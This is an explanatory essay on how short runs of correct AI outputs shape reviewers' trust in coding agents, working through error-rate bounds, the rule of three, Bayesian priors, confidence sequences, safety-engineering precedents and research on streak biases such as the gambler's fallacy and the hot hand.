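# How short runs of correct AI outputs raise reviewers' trust, and when they justify checking less

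## The reviewer's problem: when to check an AI system less

AI systems now produce finished work, such as diagnoses, translations and changes to computer programs. Often a person, here called the reviewer (writers on AI safety tend to say "overseer"), still decides whether to accept, correct or reject each output. A reviewer with limited time has to decide how much of the output to check, and the natural basis for that decision is the system's record so far. Early on, that record is short, and therefore easy to misread. Researchers have studied parts of this problem since long before language models, in gamblers, scientists, pilots and paper mill operators.

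Suppose a software team uses an AI coding agent, a program that writes code with a language model. The agent submits each finished change as a pull request, a proposal that someone has to approve before it joins the team's code. One reviewer reads every change, and the first 20 are right. She has plenty of other work, so she considers reading only one in ten from now on, chosen at random, and approving the rest unread.

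Whether that is sensible depends on at least five quantities, and the sentence "I trust it now" blurs them together.

### Five things inside "I trust it now"

The *error rate* is the share of the agent's changes, of a given kind, that are wrong, and reliability is one minus the error rate. The error rate depends on the agent and the work it gets. The reviewer doesn't know it and has only a *belief* about it. *Reliance* means approving a change and letting other people build on it, whatever she believes about the change. Her *checking rate* is the share of changes she examines, which has been 100% so far and is 10% under the new plan. Her *detection rate* is the share of wrong changes she catches when she examines them.

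The detection rate is the easiest of these to forget, because a reviewer doesn't see what she missed. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51% of those who answered the question found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed a developer who described one such "insidious" change, which fixed the reported problem but introduced a new fault in how people view their mail. The team noticed the fault only after the code was in. So a real reviewer who reports 20 good changes knows only that she found nothing wrong with them. The example assumes that all 20 were right.

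Some invented numbers show why it is worth keeping the quantities apart. Suppose 5% of the agent's changes are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones she looks at. Out of the next 1,000 changes, 50 are wrong. If she reads everything, she catches 40 and 10 get through. If she reads one in ten, she looks at about 5 of the wrong ones, catches 4, and 46 get through. Now suppose instead that the error rate is 0.5%. Reading everything lets one wrong change through, and reading one in ten lets through four or five. Her plan is the same in both cases, and so is the clean run that prompted it. (An agent that errs on one change in twenty still gets its first 20 all right more than a third of the time.)

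Reviewers also needn't check every kind of output at the same rate. Coding agents ask permission for actions such as running a command or reading a file, and a developer who reviews code strictly may still be lax about these requests. Among the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among less careful code reviewers, 67% did, which is not a clear difference.

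### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The standard account of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's 2004 review of automation research, *Trust in automation*. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour that can follow from trust. A person's beliefs about the system shape their trust, which shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow.

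Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", as Lee and See put it. Workload, lack of time, the effort of using the system and the person's confidence in their own ability often affect reliance too. A reviewer who distrusts the agent might still approve its changes unread because the release is due on Friday, and one who trusts it completely might still read every line because company policy requires it. The first case seems to be common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve agent code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

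In almost any experiment on this subject, a drop in checking and a rise in trust on a questionnaire can't be taken as proof of each other. A trusting disposition doesn't even make someone a worse checker. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for the others.

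*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. *Overtrust* is more trust than the system's reliability on the task warrants, and *distrust* is less. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

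Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it applies to particular functions of a system rather than the whole system. If the reviewer's 20 good changes were all small bug fixes, the reviewer can have well-calibrated trust in the agent's bug fixes and still have almost no idea how it would handle a database migration.

### Independent trials, priors and streaks

Reasoning about a run of successes usually assumes *independent trials*, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, as with coin tosses. This is a simplification for an AI agent. If the agent misunderstands one of the team's conventions, it will probably get every change that touches that convention wrong, so its errors cluster. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 23% of developers said they saw the same kinds of mistakes across pull requests at least half the time.

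A *prior* is what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is what they believe afterwards. Bayes' rule is the standard way to get from the prior to the posterior. It makes each possible error rate more or less credible depending on how probable the evidence would be at that rate. A nearly perfect agent would usually produce a clean run of 20, a mediocre agent occasionally would, and a bad agent almost never would. The run therefore makes it much less likely that the agent is bad and somewhat less likely that it is mediocre, but the reviewer's posterior also depends on her prior. Someone who changes their belief more than the rule prescribes *over-infers*, and someone who changes it less *under-infers*.

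Over-inference and overtrust are different faults, and a reviewer can have either without the other. A reviewer who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to a mediocre agent's lucky run will still trust the agent too much. A reviewer who starts out too suspicious of a good agent and then reads far too much into 20 successes may end up trusting it about the right amount.

A *streak* is an unbroken run of successes or of failures. Two well-known mistakes about streaks pull in opposite directions. *Hot-hand belief* is the expectation that a streak will continue because it is a streak, beyond what the overall success rate implies. The *gambler's fallacy* is the expectation that a streak of independent outcomes will reverse. After 20 good changes the first would make the reviewer relax, while the second would have her thinking that a bad one is due. (Simply expecting the 21st change to be right is neither.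 If she didn't know the error rate, 20 successes are evidence that it is low.)

The *law of small numbers* is the mistaken belief that a small sample closely resembles the population it came from. The name comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1971), *Belief in the law of small numbers*, and is a play on the law of large numbers, the theorem that very large samples do resemble their populations. One of their examples is close to the reviewer's position. A psychologist wants to know which of two toys infants prefer, and four of the first five infants choose the same toy. Many psychologists, they suggest, would feel some confidence that the preference is real. But if infants had no preference, a result at least that lopsided would still occur three times in eight. They gave their questionnaires to people at meetings of psychologists, including mathematical psychologists, so ignorance of statistics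 can't explain the answers. They write that believers in the law have "undue confidence in early trends".

### Why she can't just keep reading everything

If checking took no time or effort, the reviewer would go on reading every change, and her beliefs about the agent would matter little.

If a careful review takes fifteen minutes, reviewing 1,000 changes takes 250 hours. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that the median developer spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At eight hours a week, 1,000 changes would take about 31 weeks. The amount of code to review has also grown, and 56% of the developers said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce.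 Newman and colleagues found no sign that developers who use AI for review have less trouble keeping up, though most of them thought it improved the quality of their reviews.

A reviewer who has to check everything can do so by skimming. Her checking rate then stays at 100% while her detection rate falls, and the process still looks thorough in the records. Something like this may already be happening. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of developers said they fall short of the thorough review they wanted to do more often than they did before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said less often. A reviewer might catch more errors by reading one output in ten carefully than by skimming them all.

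Reviewers have long checked work less closely when its author has a good track record. One interviewee recalled that if a colleague's code typically worked, "you don't review it as rigorously", and complained that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because nobody can tell how much the human author was involved. The reviewer in the example wants to check the agent's work less closely because of the agent's own track record.

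Too little trust also does damage. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the review of AI-written code as a calibration problem, in which relying on the AI too much lets bad code through and relying on it too little means discarding useful work. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured both errors in medical diagnosis. Doctors worked through 30 cases each, giving their own diagnosis, seeing a simulated AI's, and then making a final decision. After every case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower, and rejected 68% of its correct ones when trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Going by these rates, rejecting good advice was the bigger problem. But the experiments were small, with 20 doctors per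 condition, and trust varied on its own, so the figures don't prove that trust caused the differences.

### The claim

The worry about short records is that people infer too much from a few successes, then check less, and so let errors through. This sounds plausible, but each part needs testing because any one could be false even if the others are true.

Researchers disagree about whether people over-infer. Tversky and Kahneman note that the psychologist Ward Edwards had argued that people extract too little certainty from data, and they reply that their own respondents extracted too much. The results of an experiment with AI are closer to Edwards's view. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to estimate an AI's accuracy as they watched it succeed and fail. The estimates moved in the right direction, but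 about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes.

Correct outputs may also have little effect on trust, because people have largely decided how much to trust an AI before they see any. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that reliance on AI advisers tended to be high from the first trials and fell only with evidence of error. Code reviewers may start with less trust. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% said they initially trust AI-written changes less than human ones. A run of correct outputs can add little trust when a reviewer already has plenty, but a suspicious reviewer may need one just to reach a fair view.

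A sensible reviewer checks less as good evidence comes in, so checking less after a run of successes isn't by itself a fault. The fault is checking less than the error rate and the stakes call for, which engineers call *automation complacency*, and from outside it can look exactly like learning. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that reviewers of agent code approve more and comment less as they gain experience, though they concede that this could be rational if the agents were improving. In other cases, reviewers may check little without having seen a run of successes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may look at a change without leaving a comment.

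Whether errors then get through depends on how many there are and how good the checks were. In the earlier example of 50 wrong changes in 1,000, if the reviewer catches only 20% of the wrong changes she reads because they look plausible, reading everything lets 40 through and reading one in ten lets 49 through. Checking less adds 9 errors, whereas it would add 36 for a reviewer who caught 80%. A reviewer who catches fewer errors therefore loses less by checking less, and in this case 40 of the 49 errors would have got through even if she had kept reading everything.

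## What a run of correct outputs proves about the error rate

A run of correct outputs puts an upper limit on the error rate, and after a short run that limit is high. Suppose the coding agent gets a share p of its changes wrong, and each result is independent. It then gets n changes in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that errs on 30% of its changes would get 20 in a row right less than 0.1% of the time, so a reviewer who has seen 20 correct changes can dismiss an error rate that high. An agent that errs on 10% would do it 12% of the time, so she can't rule out a 10% error rate.

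By convention, statisticians rule out the error rates that would produce the clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining error rate, p, is called the 95% upper limit. For a run of n clean outputs, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 clean outputs, the limit is 13.9%, or about one wrong output in seven.

The limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30. They had in mind a surgeon who reads a report of zero complications, or who hasn't yet had a disaster with a procedure.

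| Clean outputs in a row | Exact 95% upper limit on the error rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Lowering the upper limit on the error rate from 5% to 1% takes 240 more correct outputs, and lowering it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 2,700 more. A single error raises the limit less than one might expect. If one of the reviewer's 20 changes had been wrong, the limit would have been 22%.

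The limit covers only errors the reviewer would have noticed. If she catches 80% of the wrong changes she reads, the limit on the actual error rate is 13.9% divided by 0.8, or about 17%.

The limit also depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the 20 changes came in four batches of five, and each batch was bound to be either all right or all wrong, she has seen only four independent results, and the limit is 53%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for such clustering by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a program fails on one execution given that it failed on the one before.

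### What the run predicts about the next outputs

The 95% is how often the method works, not the probability that this particular agent's error rate is below the limit. To get a probability about this agent, or about its next change, the reviewer needs a prior.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n correct outputs and no errors, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next output is correct. For the reviewer, who has seen 20 correct outputs, that is 21/22, or about 95%. But she plans to accept many more changes without checking them. The probability that the next m outputs are all correct is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so for the next 100 it is 21/121, or about 17%.

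(Multiplying 21/22 by itself 100 times would give only 1%. That calculation treats the error rate as known. In fact, the agent might be nearly perfect, in which case it would probably get all 100 right, and this possibility pulls the figure up.)

Under this prior, after any run of n correct outputs, there is a 50% chance that the next n + 1 will all be correct too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the equivalent for software that runs continuously. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about the software's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing.

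Most reviewers already know something about an agent, though. A reviewer can express what she believes as a *Beta distribution*, a prior that works like an imaginary earlier record of a errors and b successes. The uniform prior is equivalent to one of each. A real run of n successes adds n to b, so the expected error rate becomes a/(a + b + n). The table below applies this to the same 20 good changes.

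| Prior | Expected error rate before | Expected error rate after 20 clean outputs | Chance that the next 100 are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1 error, 1 success) | 50% | 4.5% | 17% |
| Jeffreys (half an error, half a success) | 50% | 2.4% | 41% |
| Suspicious (2 errors, 8 successes) | 20% | 6.7% | 5% |
| Favourable (1 error, 99 successes) | 1% | 0.8% | 54% |
| Very favourable (1 error, 999 successes) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 91% |

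Statisticians use both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior to represent ignorance, but after 20 good changes, the uniform prior gives a 17% chance of 100 more and the Jeffreys prior gives 41%. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on error rates very close to zero, and 20 outputs are too few to show whether that weight is justified. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to carry no information can lead to conflicting conclusions when nothing has gone wrong yet. It recommends putting what one actually knows into the prior.

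In the bottom two rows, the run has hardly any effect. With the favourable prior, the chance that the next 100 changes would all be good was 50% before the run and 54% after its 20 successes. If the reviewer ends up confident in the agent, it's because she started out confident, and somebody should ask what that initial confidence was based on.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. They accept that such a belief can be legitimate when it rests on a long record of similar products, but the record may be too small, or the new product may not really belong with the old ones. They say nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They also apply the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula to development methods. From a uniform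 prior, a method that has produced five successful systems out of five has a one in seven chance of failing on the sixth.

A reviewer can justify a strong prior about the agent's error rate if, for example, another team has carefully checked 5,000 changes by the same version of the agent on similar code. A vendor's score on a public benchmark or a good experience with last year's model is much weaker support, because the work or the agent is different.

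### When a check stops paying for itself

Whether a 5% or a 0.1% error rate is low enough to stop checking depends on what an error costs and what a check costs. Checking an output is worthwhile if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. If a missed error costs L and a check costs c, the reviewer should stop checking when the error rate is below c/L.

Suppose a review takes fifteen minutes and a missed error takes 250 hours to fix, which is 1,000 times as long. Skipping reviews then saves time on average only if the error rate is below 0.1%. After 20 correct changes, starting from a uniform prior, the expected error rate is 4.5%, so each change the reviewer approves unread saves one review but adds, on average, as much repair work as 45 reviews. To bring the 95% upper limit on the error rate down to 0.1%, she would need 2,995 correct changes in a row, which would take about 750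 hours to review.

That may be too strict. The expected error rate from a uniform prior reaches 0.1% after 998 clean changes, a third as many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using 95% limits to be conservative can backfire in decision calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits. If the aim is to minimise average cost, the expected rate is the right number. The upper limit makes more sense when a reviewer has to satisfy someone who doesn't share her prior.

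A short run can be enough when a missed error costs little. If it costs only ten times as much as a check, the threshold is a 10% error rate, which the reviewer reaches after 9 clean outputs by the expected rate or 29 by the 95% limit. On a uniform prior, her 20 good changes justify stopping whenever a missed error costs less than 22 checks. The reasoning "20 out of 20, so I can relax" is therefore flawed because it leaves out the cost of a missed error.

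Reviewers who miss some errors can use the same rule. A check prevents a loss only if it catches an error, so reviewers should compare c/L with the rate at which their checks catch errors. A run of checks that find nothing puts an upper limit on that rate. A careless reviewer therefore needs the same 2,995 clean results as a careful one to justify stopping. Those results may show only that her own checks aren't worth the time, and better checks might be.

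The rule also leaves out the information that a check provides. A reviewer who stops checking altogether won't find out if the agent gets worse, which is a reason to keep sampling a few outputs even below the threshold.

### Why waiting for a streak misleads

So far the 20 good changes have been the agent's first 20. Often, though, a reviewer sees the agent make some errors first, then relaxes once it has got 20 changes in a row right. That run is much weaker evidence, because almost any agent will eventually produce one.

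The average wait is easy to work out. Let s be the probability that an output is right, and E(r) the average number of outputs until the first run of r successes. To complete a run of r, the agent must first complete a run of r − 1, which takes E(r − 1) outputs on average, and then produce one more. With probability s that one is right and the run is complete. Otherwise, the agent starts again from nothing. So E(r) = E(r − 1) + 1 + (1 − s) × E(r), which gives E(r) = (E(r − 1) + 1)/s, and working up from E(0) = 0 gives

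E(r) = (1/s^r − 1)/(1 − s).

An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting its first 20 outputs right, but a 55% chance of getting 20 in a row right somewhere in its first 60. On average, it needs about 72 outputs to produce a run of 20 correct ones, and it gets about seven of those 72 wrong.

An agent that is right 80% of the time will eventually produce 20 correct outputs in a row, though it needs about 429 outputs on average and makes about 86 errors along the way. A reviewer who looks only at those last 20 outputs and consults the table will conclude that the error rate is at most 14%, when it is 20%. If she is willing to wait as long as it takes for such a run, her "95%" limit is certain to be wrong.

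A reviewer can consult the table after every output, and it remains valid, as long as she starts the count at the very first output and ends it at the first error. For an agent that errs 10% of the time, the limit drops below 10% only after 29 clean outputs, and such an agent gets that far less than 5% of the time. If anything, the limit tends to be too high on an initial run. When the blog Decision Science News simulated the rule of three and stopped each count halfway to the first defect, almost all of the upper limits were above the true rate. The table stops being valid if she restarts the count after each error and ignores the earlier outputs.

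A reviewer can use Bayes' rule to avoid overrating a recent run of correct outputs, as long as she applies it to the whole record. Suppose 7 of 72 outputs were wrong, but the last 20 were all correct. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next output is correct is 66/74, or 89%. If she counted only the last 20, she would get 95%.

A reviewer who doesn't want to rely on a prior can use a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true error rate if she chooses the sample size in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every output, and there is at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true rate. This guarantee holds however often she looks and whenever she stops, even right after a lucky run.

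One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each output at odds that would be fair if the error rate were p. If the rate is p, he has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty dollars, so if he reaches it, the reviewer can reject p. If he chooses his bets by updating a uniform prior, then after n outputs with k errors he has 1/((n + 1) × P) dollars, where P is the probability of exactly k errors in n outputs at error rate p. The interval contains every value of p for which he has less than twenty dollars.

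This freedom makes the interval wider. If the first 20 outputs are all correct, the upper limit is 26% instead of 14%, and if the first 299 are, it is 2.9% instead of 1%. But the interval uses the whole record. For the agent with 86 errors in 429 outputs, it runs from about 14% to 27%, regardless of the order in which the errors came.

### The same arithmetic in safety engineering

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with systems whose failure could kill people. A frequently quoted requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an assessor with no prior beliefs would need to see the software run for a billion hours without failure before she could estimate its median time to failure at a billion hours.

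Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the probability of at least one failure in n inputs. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculate that a tester would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a single failure with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

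Faster testing helps some systems. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a program receives one input a day in service, but a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, which shortens testing to 1.32 years. The tester also has to determine whether each answer was right, and they note that this often takes much longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited this argument and found that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The doubt was now whether one could trust the test oracle, which decides whether an answer is correct. Reviewers of AI output are in much the same position, because an agent can produce 3,000 changes quickly enough, but it is hard to know which of them are right.

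The argument reached a wider audience through research on self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far the cars would have to drive to prove they are safe. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Solving the formula behind the table above for n shows that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

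That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars do kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, showing the difference with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Common failures are much easier to measure. For reported crashes, which happen 190 times per 100 million miles, 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough.

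A decade later, Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Those miles included failures, so the 275-million-mile test for failure-free driving doesn't apply. But Waymo can now compare crash rates directly, and it reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Kalra and Paddock had asked what test-driving could prove before release, whereas Waymo collected this evidence largely after release, while carrying passengers.

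A record is also evidence only about the version of the system that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini discuss programs whose developers fix each fault they find, and give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later fixes improve reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time afterwards. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. If the reviewer's team rewrites the agent's instructions after an error, or the vendor replaces the model, the old run is evidence about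 a different agent.

### Combining the run with other evidence

Reviewers don't have to rely on the run alone. They may also know that the agent's changes pass a large set of automated tests, or that a similar agent did well elsewhere. Kalra and Paddock likewise call for simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies alongside test-driving.

Littlewood and Strigini agree that several kinds of evidence justify more confidence than one, but they expect the gain to be modest. In their example, a product comes from a process with a good record and then passes a long test without failure. Because the process record is limited, it supports only a moderately strong prior, and the final confidence is higher than the test alone would justify, but not dramatically higher. Their reliability targets were extreme, however, and in 2011 they objected to readers who had drawn a fixed numerical limit from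 their work. How much one can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Additional evidence can help a reviewer who needs an error rate of 1% far more than an engineer who needs a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to use such evidence without inventing a complete prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that most assessors can't defend. The assessor therefore states only the part she can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with that part gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Earlier versions assumed that no failures had occurred. The 2019 paper extends the method to records with some failures, because AI systems do fail in operation.

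In the coding example, suppose the reviewer has good grounds to be 90% sure that the agent's error rate is no higher than 0.01%, and she wants to be 95% sure that it is no higher than 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts 90% of her belief exactly at 0.01% and the other 10% just above 0.1%. With that prior, she needs 830 correct outputs in a row, over 2,000 fewer than the 2,995 she needed without any prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the test mileage required for cars to a feasible level.

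If she is only 50% sure at the start, the same calculation requires 3,270 clean outputs, more than she would need with no prior. Weak outside evidence doesn't help under a method this cautious. If she starts out 90% sure, her original run of 20 would raise her confidence to 90.2%.

Some recent work applies the method to systems that change or enter service in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer limits exposure early on and uses the growing record of safe operation to justify increasing it. It also describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on using evidence from before a software change to assess the changed software, which requires assuming that the change was an improvement.

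Littlewood and Strigini mention another option, which is to design the system so that its software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time didn't allow anyone to assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good it seemed, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate protection. A software team can do something similar by making changes easy to undo. If that reduces the loss caused by a missed error from the equivalent of 1,000 checks to 50, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 2%, and the clean run the reviewer needs for a 95% limit falls from 2,995 to 149.

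## How people read streaks, and whether they read AI streaks differently

Most reviewers form an impression from a run of correct outputs rather than calculating an upper limit or a posterior. Psychologists have studied such impressions since at least the 1950s, often with coin tosses or basketball, and only recently with AI.

### One error, two opposite expectations

Much of this research starts from the law of small numbers. Tversky and Kahneman illustrated it with a question about a city whose eighth graders are known to have an average IQ of 100. Someone picks 50 at random, and the first child tested has an IQ of 150. What average should we expect for the 50? The answer is 101, because the other 49 should average 100. *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) reports that when Abraham and Schulz repeated the question in 1984, 13 of 22 people said 100 and only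 3 said 101. An answer of 100 makes sense only if the other children tend to score below average, to make up for the first.

The same idea produces the gambler's fallacy. In an unpublished 1987 experiment by Gold and Hester, which Rabin describes, students heard the results of a series of coin flips that ended in four reds. They could then take 70 points for certain or gamble on the next flip for 100. Of those who needed another red to win, 24 of 29 took the certain points, compared with 8 of 30 who needed black. When the experimenters paused for 24 minutes before that flip, the gap shrank to 18 of 32 who needed red and 13 of 29 who needed black, as if students believed the coin was less likely to compensate after a rest.

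People also make this mistake with money at stake. In one New Jersey lottery, the winners shared the pot, so a number that few people had picked paid more. Winning numbers that had already won in the past week paid $349 on average, though there were only eight of them, and those that hadn't won for eight weeks paid $260. In Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, people who were paid for accuracy still exaggerated how balanced short random sequences would be. In an older experiment, though, air force trainees who predicted a sequence of 1,000 signals showed the gambler's fallacy in the first 200 and the opposite pattern in the last 600. Nobody had told them how the signals were generated, so they may have been trying to learn the rate.

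That difference matters because the law of small numbers has another effect when people don't know the rate. To someone who thinks a mediocre system's successes and failures must soon balance out, a few successes in a row look like proof that the system isn't mediocre.

Rabin models both effects with an imaginary urn. Suppose an AI system gets either 50% or 75% of its outputs right, and the reviewer considers both rates equally likely. Its first two outputs are right. A 50% system would get both right 25% of the time (1/2 × 1/2), and a 75% system would do so 56% of the time (3/4 × 3/4). By Bayes' rule, the probability that this is the 75% system is therefore 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.25), or 69%.

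A believer in the law of small numbers applies Bayes' rule too, but imagines drawing the outputs from an urn of four balls without putting any back. For the 50% system, the urn holds two successes and two failures, so the probability of two successes in a row is 2/4 × 1/3, or 17%. For the 75% system, it holds three successes and one failure, so the probability is 3/4 × 2/3, or 50%. After seeing two successes in a row, the believer is 75% sure that the system is the better one.

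To handle longer sequences, Rabin assumes the believer imagines a fresh urn after every two draws, which he admits is artificial. The table shows the results for this example.

| | Bayes' rule | Urn of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first output is right | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Chance that the second is right, after one success | 65% | 53% |
| Belief in the better system after two successes | 69% | 75% |
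| Chance that the third is right, after two successes | 67% | 69% |
| Belief in the better system after two failures | 20% | 0% |

The believer is too pessimistic about the next output after one success and slightly too optimistic after two. The effect on the third output is small here, and it shrinks as the urn gets bigger. With eight balls in the urn, the believer is 71% confident after two successes that the system is the better one.

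The last row implies that the believer will sooner or later be certain that the better system is the worse one, even if it has been right three times out of four all along. A 75% system gets both outputs in a pair wrong one time in sixteen, but an urn with a single failure in it can't produce two, so the believer then rules out the 75% rate. Rabin gives a similar example about financial analysts, and calls it extreme. More generally, believers in his model read too much into a few outcomes, but after a long sequence they tend to think the rate is closer to 50% than it is. *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers* (Noor and Payró, 2026) presents a different model, in which people think a coin corrects its own imbalances but never rule out the true rate.

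Suppose a company gives two tasks each to eight AI agents that all succeed half the time. On average, two agents will get both tasks right and two will get both wrong. Someone who expects every average agent to get one task right and one wrong will think two agents are good and two are bad, even though all eight are the same. If the company then drops the "bad" agents and keeps using the "good" ones, it will eventually learn that the "good" ones are average, but not that the ones it dropped were average too. Rabin shows that someone who reasons this way ends up underestimating how good the average source is.

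### The hot hand in basketball

In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky used the law of small numbers to explain why basketball fans believe in the hot hand. If people expect chance to alternate more than it does, an ordinary run of hits looks too long to be luck, so they conclude that the player is "hot". To test whether players really get hot, the researchers had 26 players from Cornell's teams take up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which each player was expected to hit about half. The players hit 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses in a row, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers called the belief in the hot hand "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

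This was the standard view for about thirty years. Then Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the test. They explain it with three flips of a fair coin. Someone writes down every flip that immediately follows a head and calculates what share of them are heads.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
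| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them contain a flip to write down. The average share of heads in those six is 5/12, or about 42%, rather than the expected 1/2. Four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads, as expected from a fair coin. The average is too low because it weights each sequence equally, so HHH, which contributes two heads, counts no more than HTT, which contributes one tail.

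The same problem arises in basketball data. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of going in, should be expected to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players shot 4 points better, which is 12 points more than chance would give. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the figures player by player, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13 among the 25 players for whom it could be calculated. For comparison, the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points.

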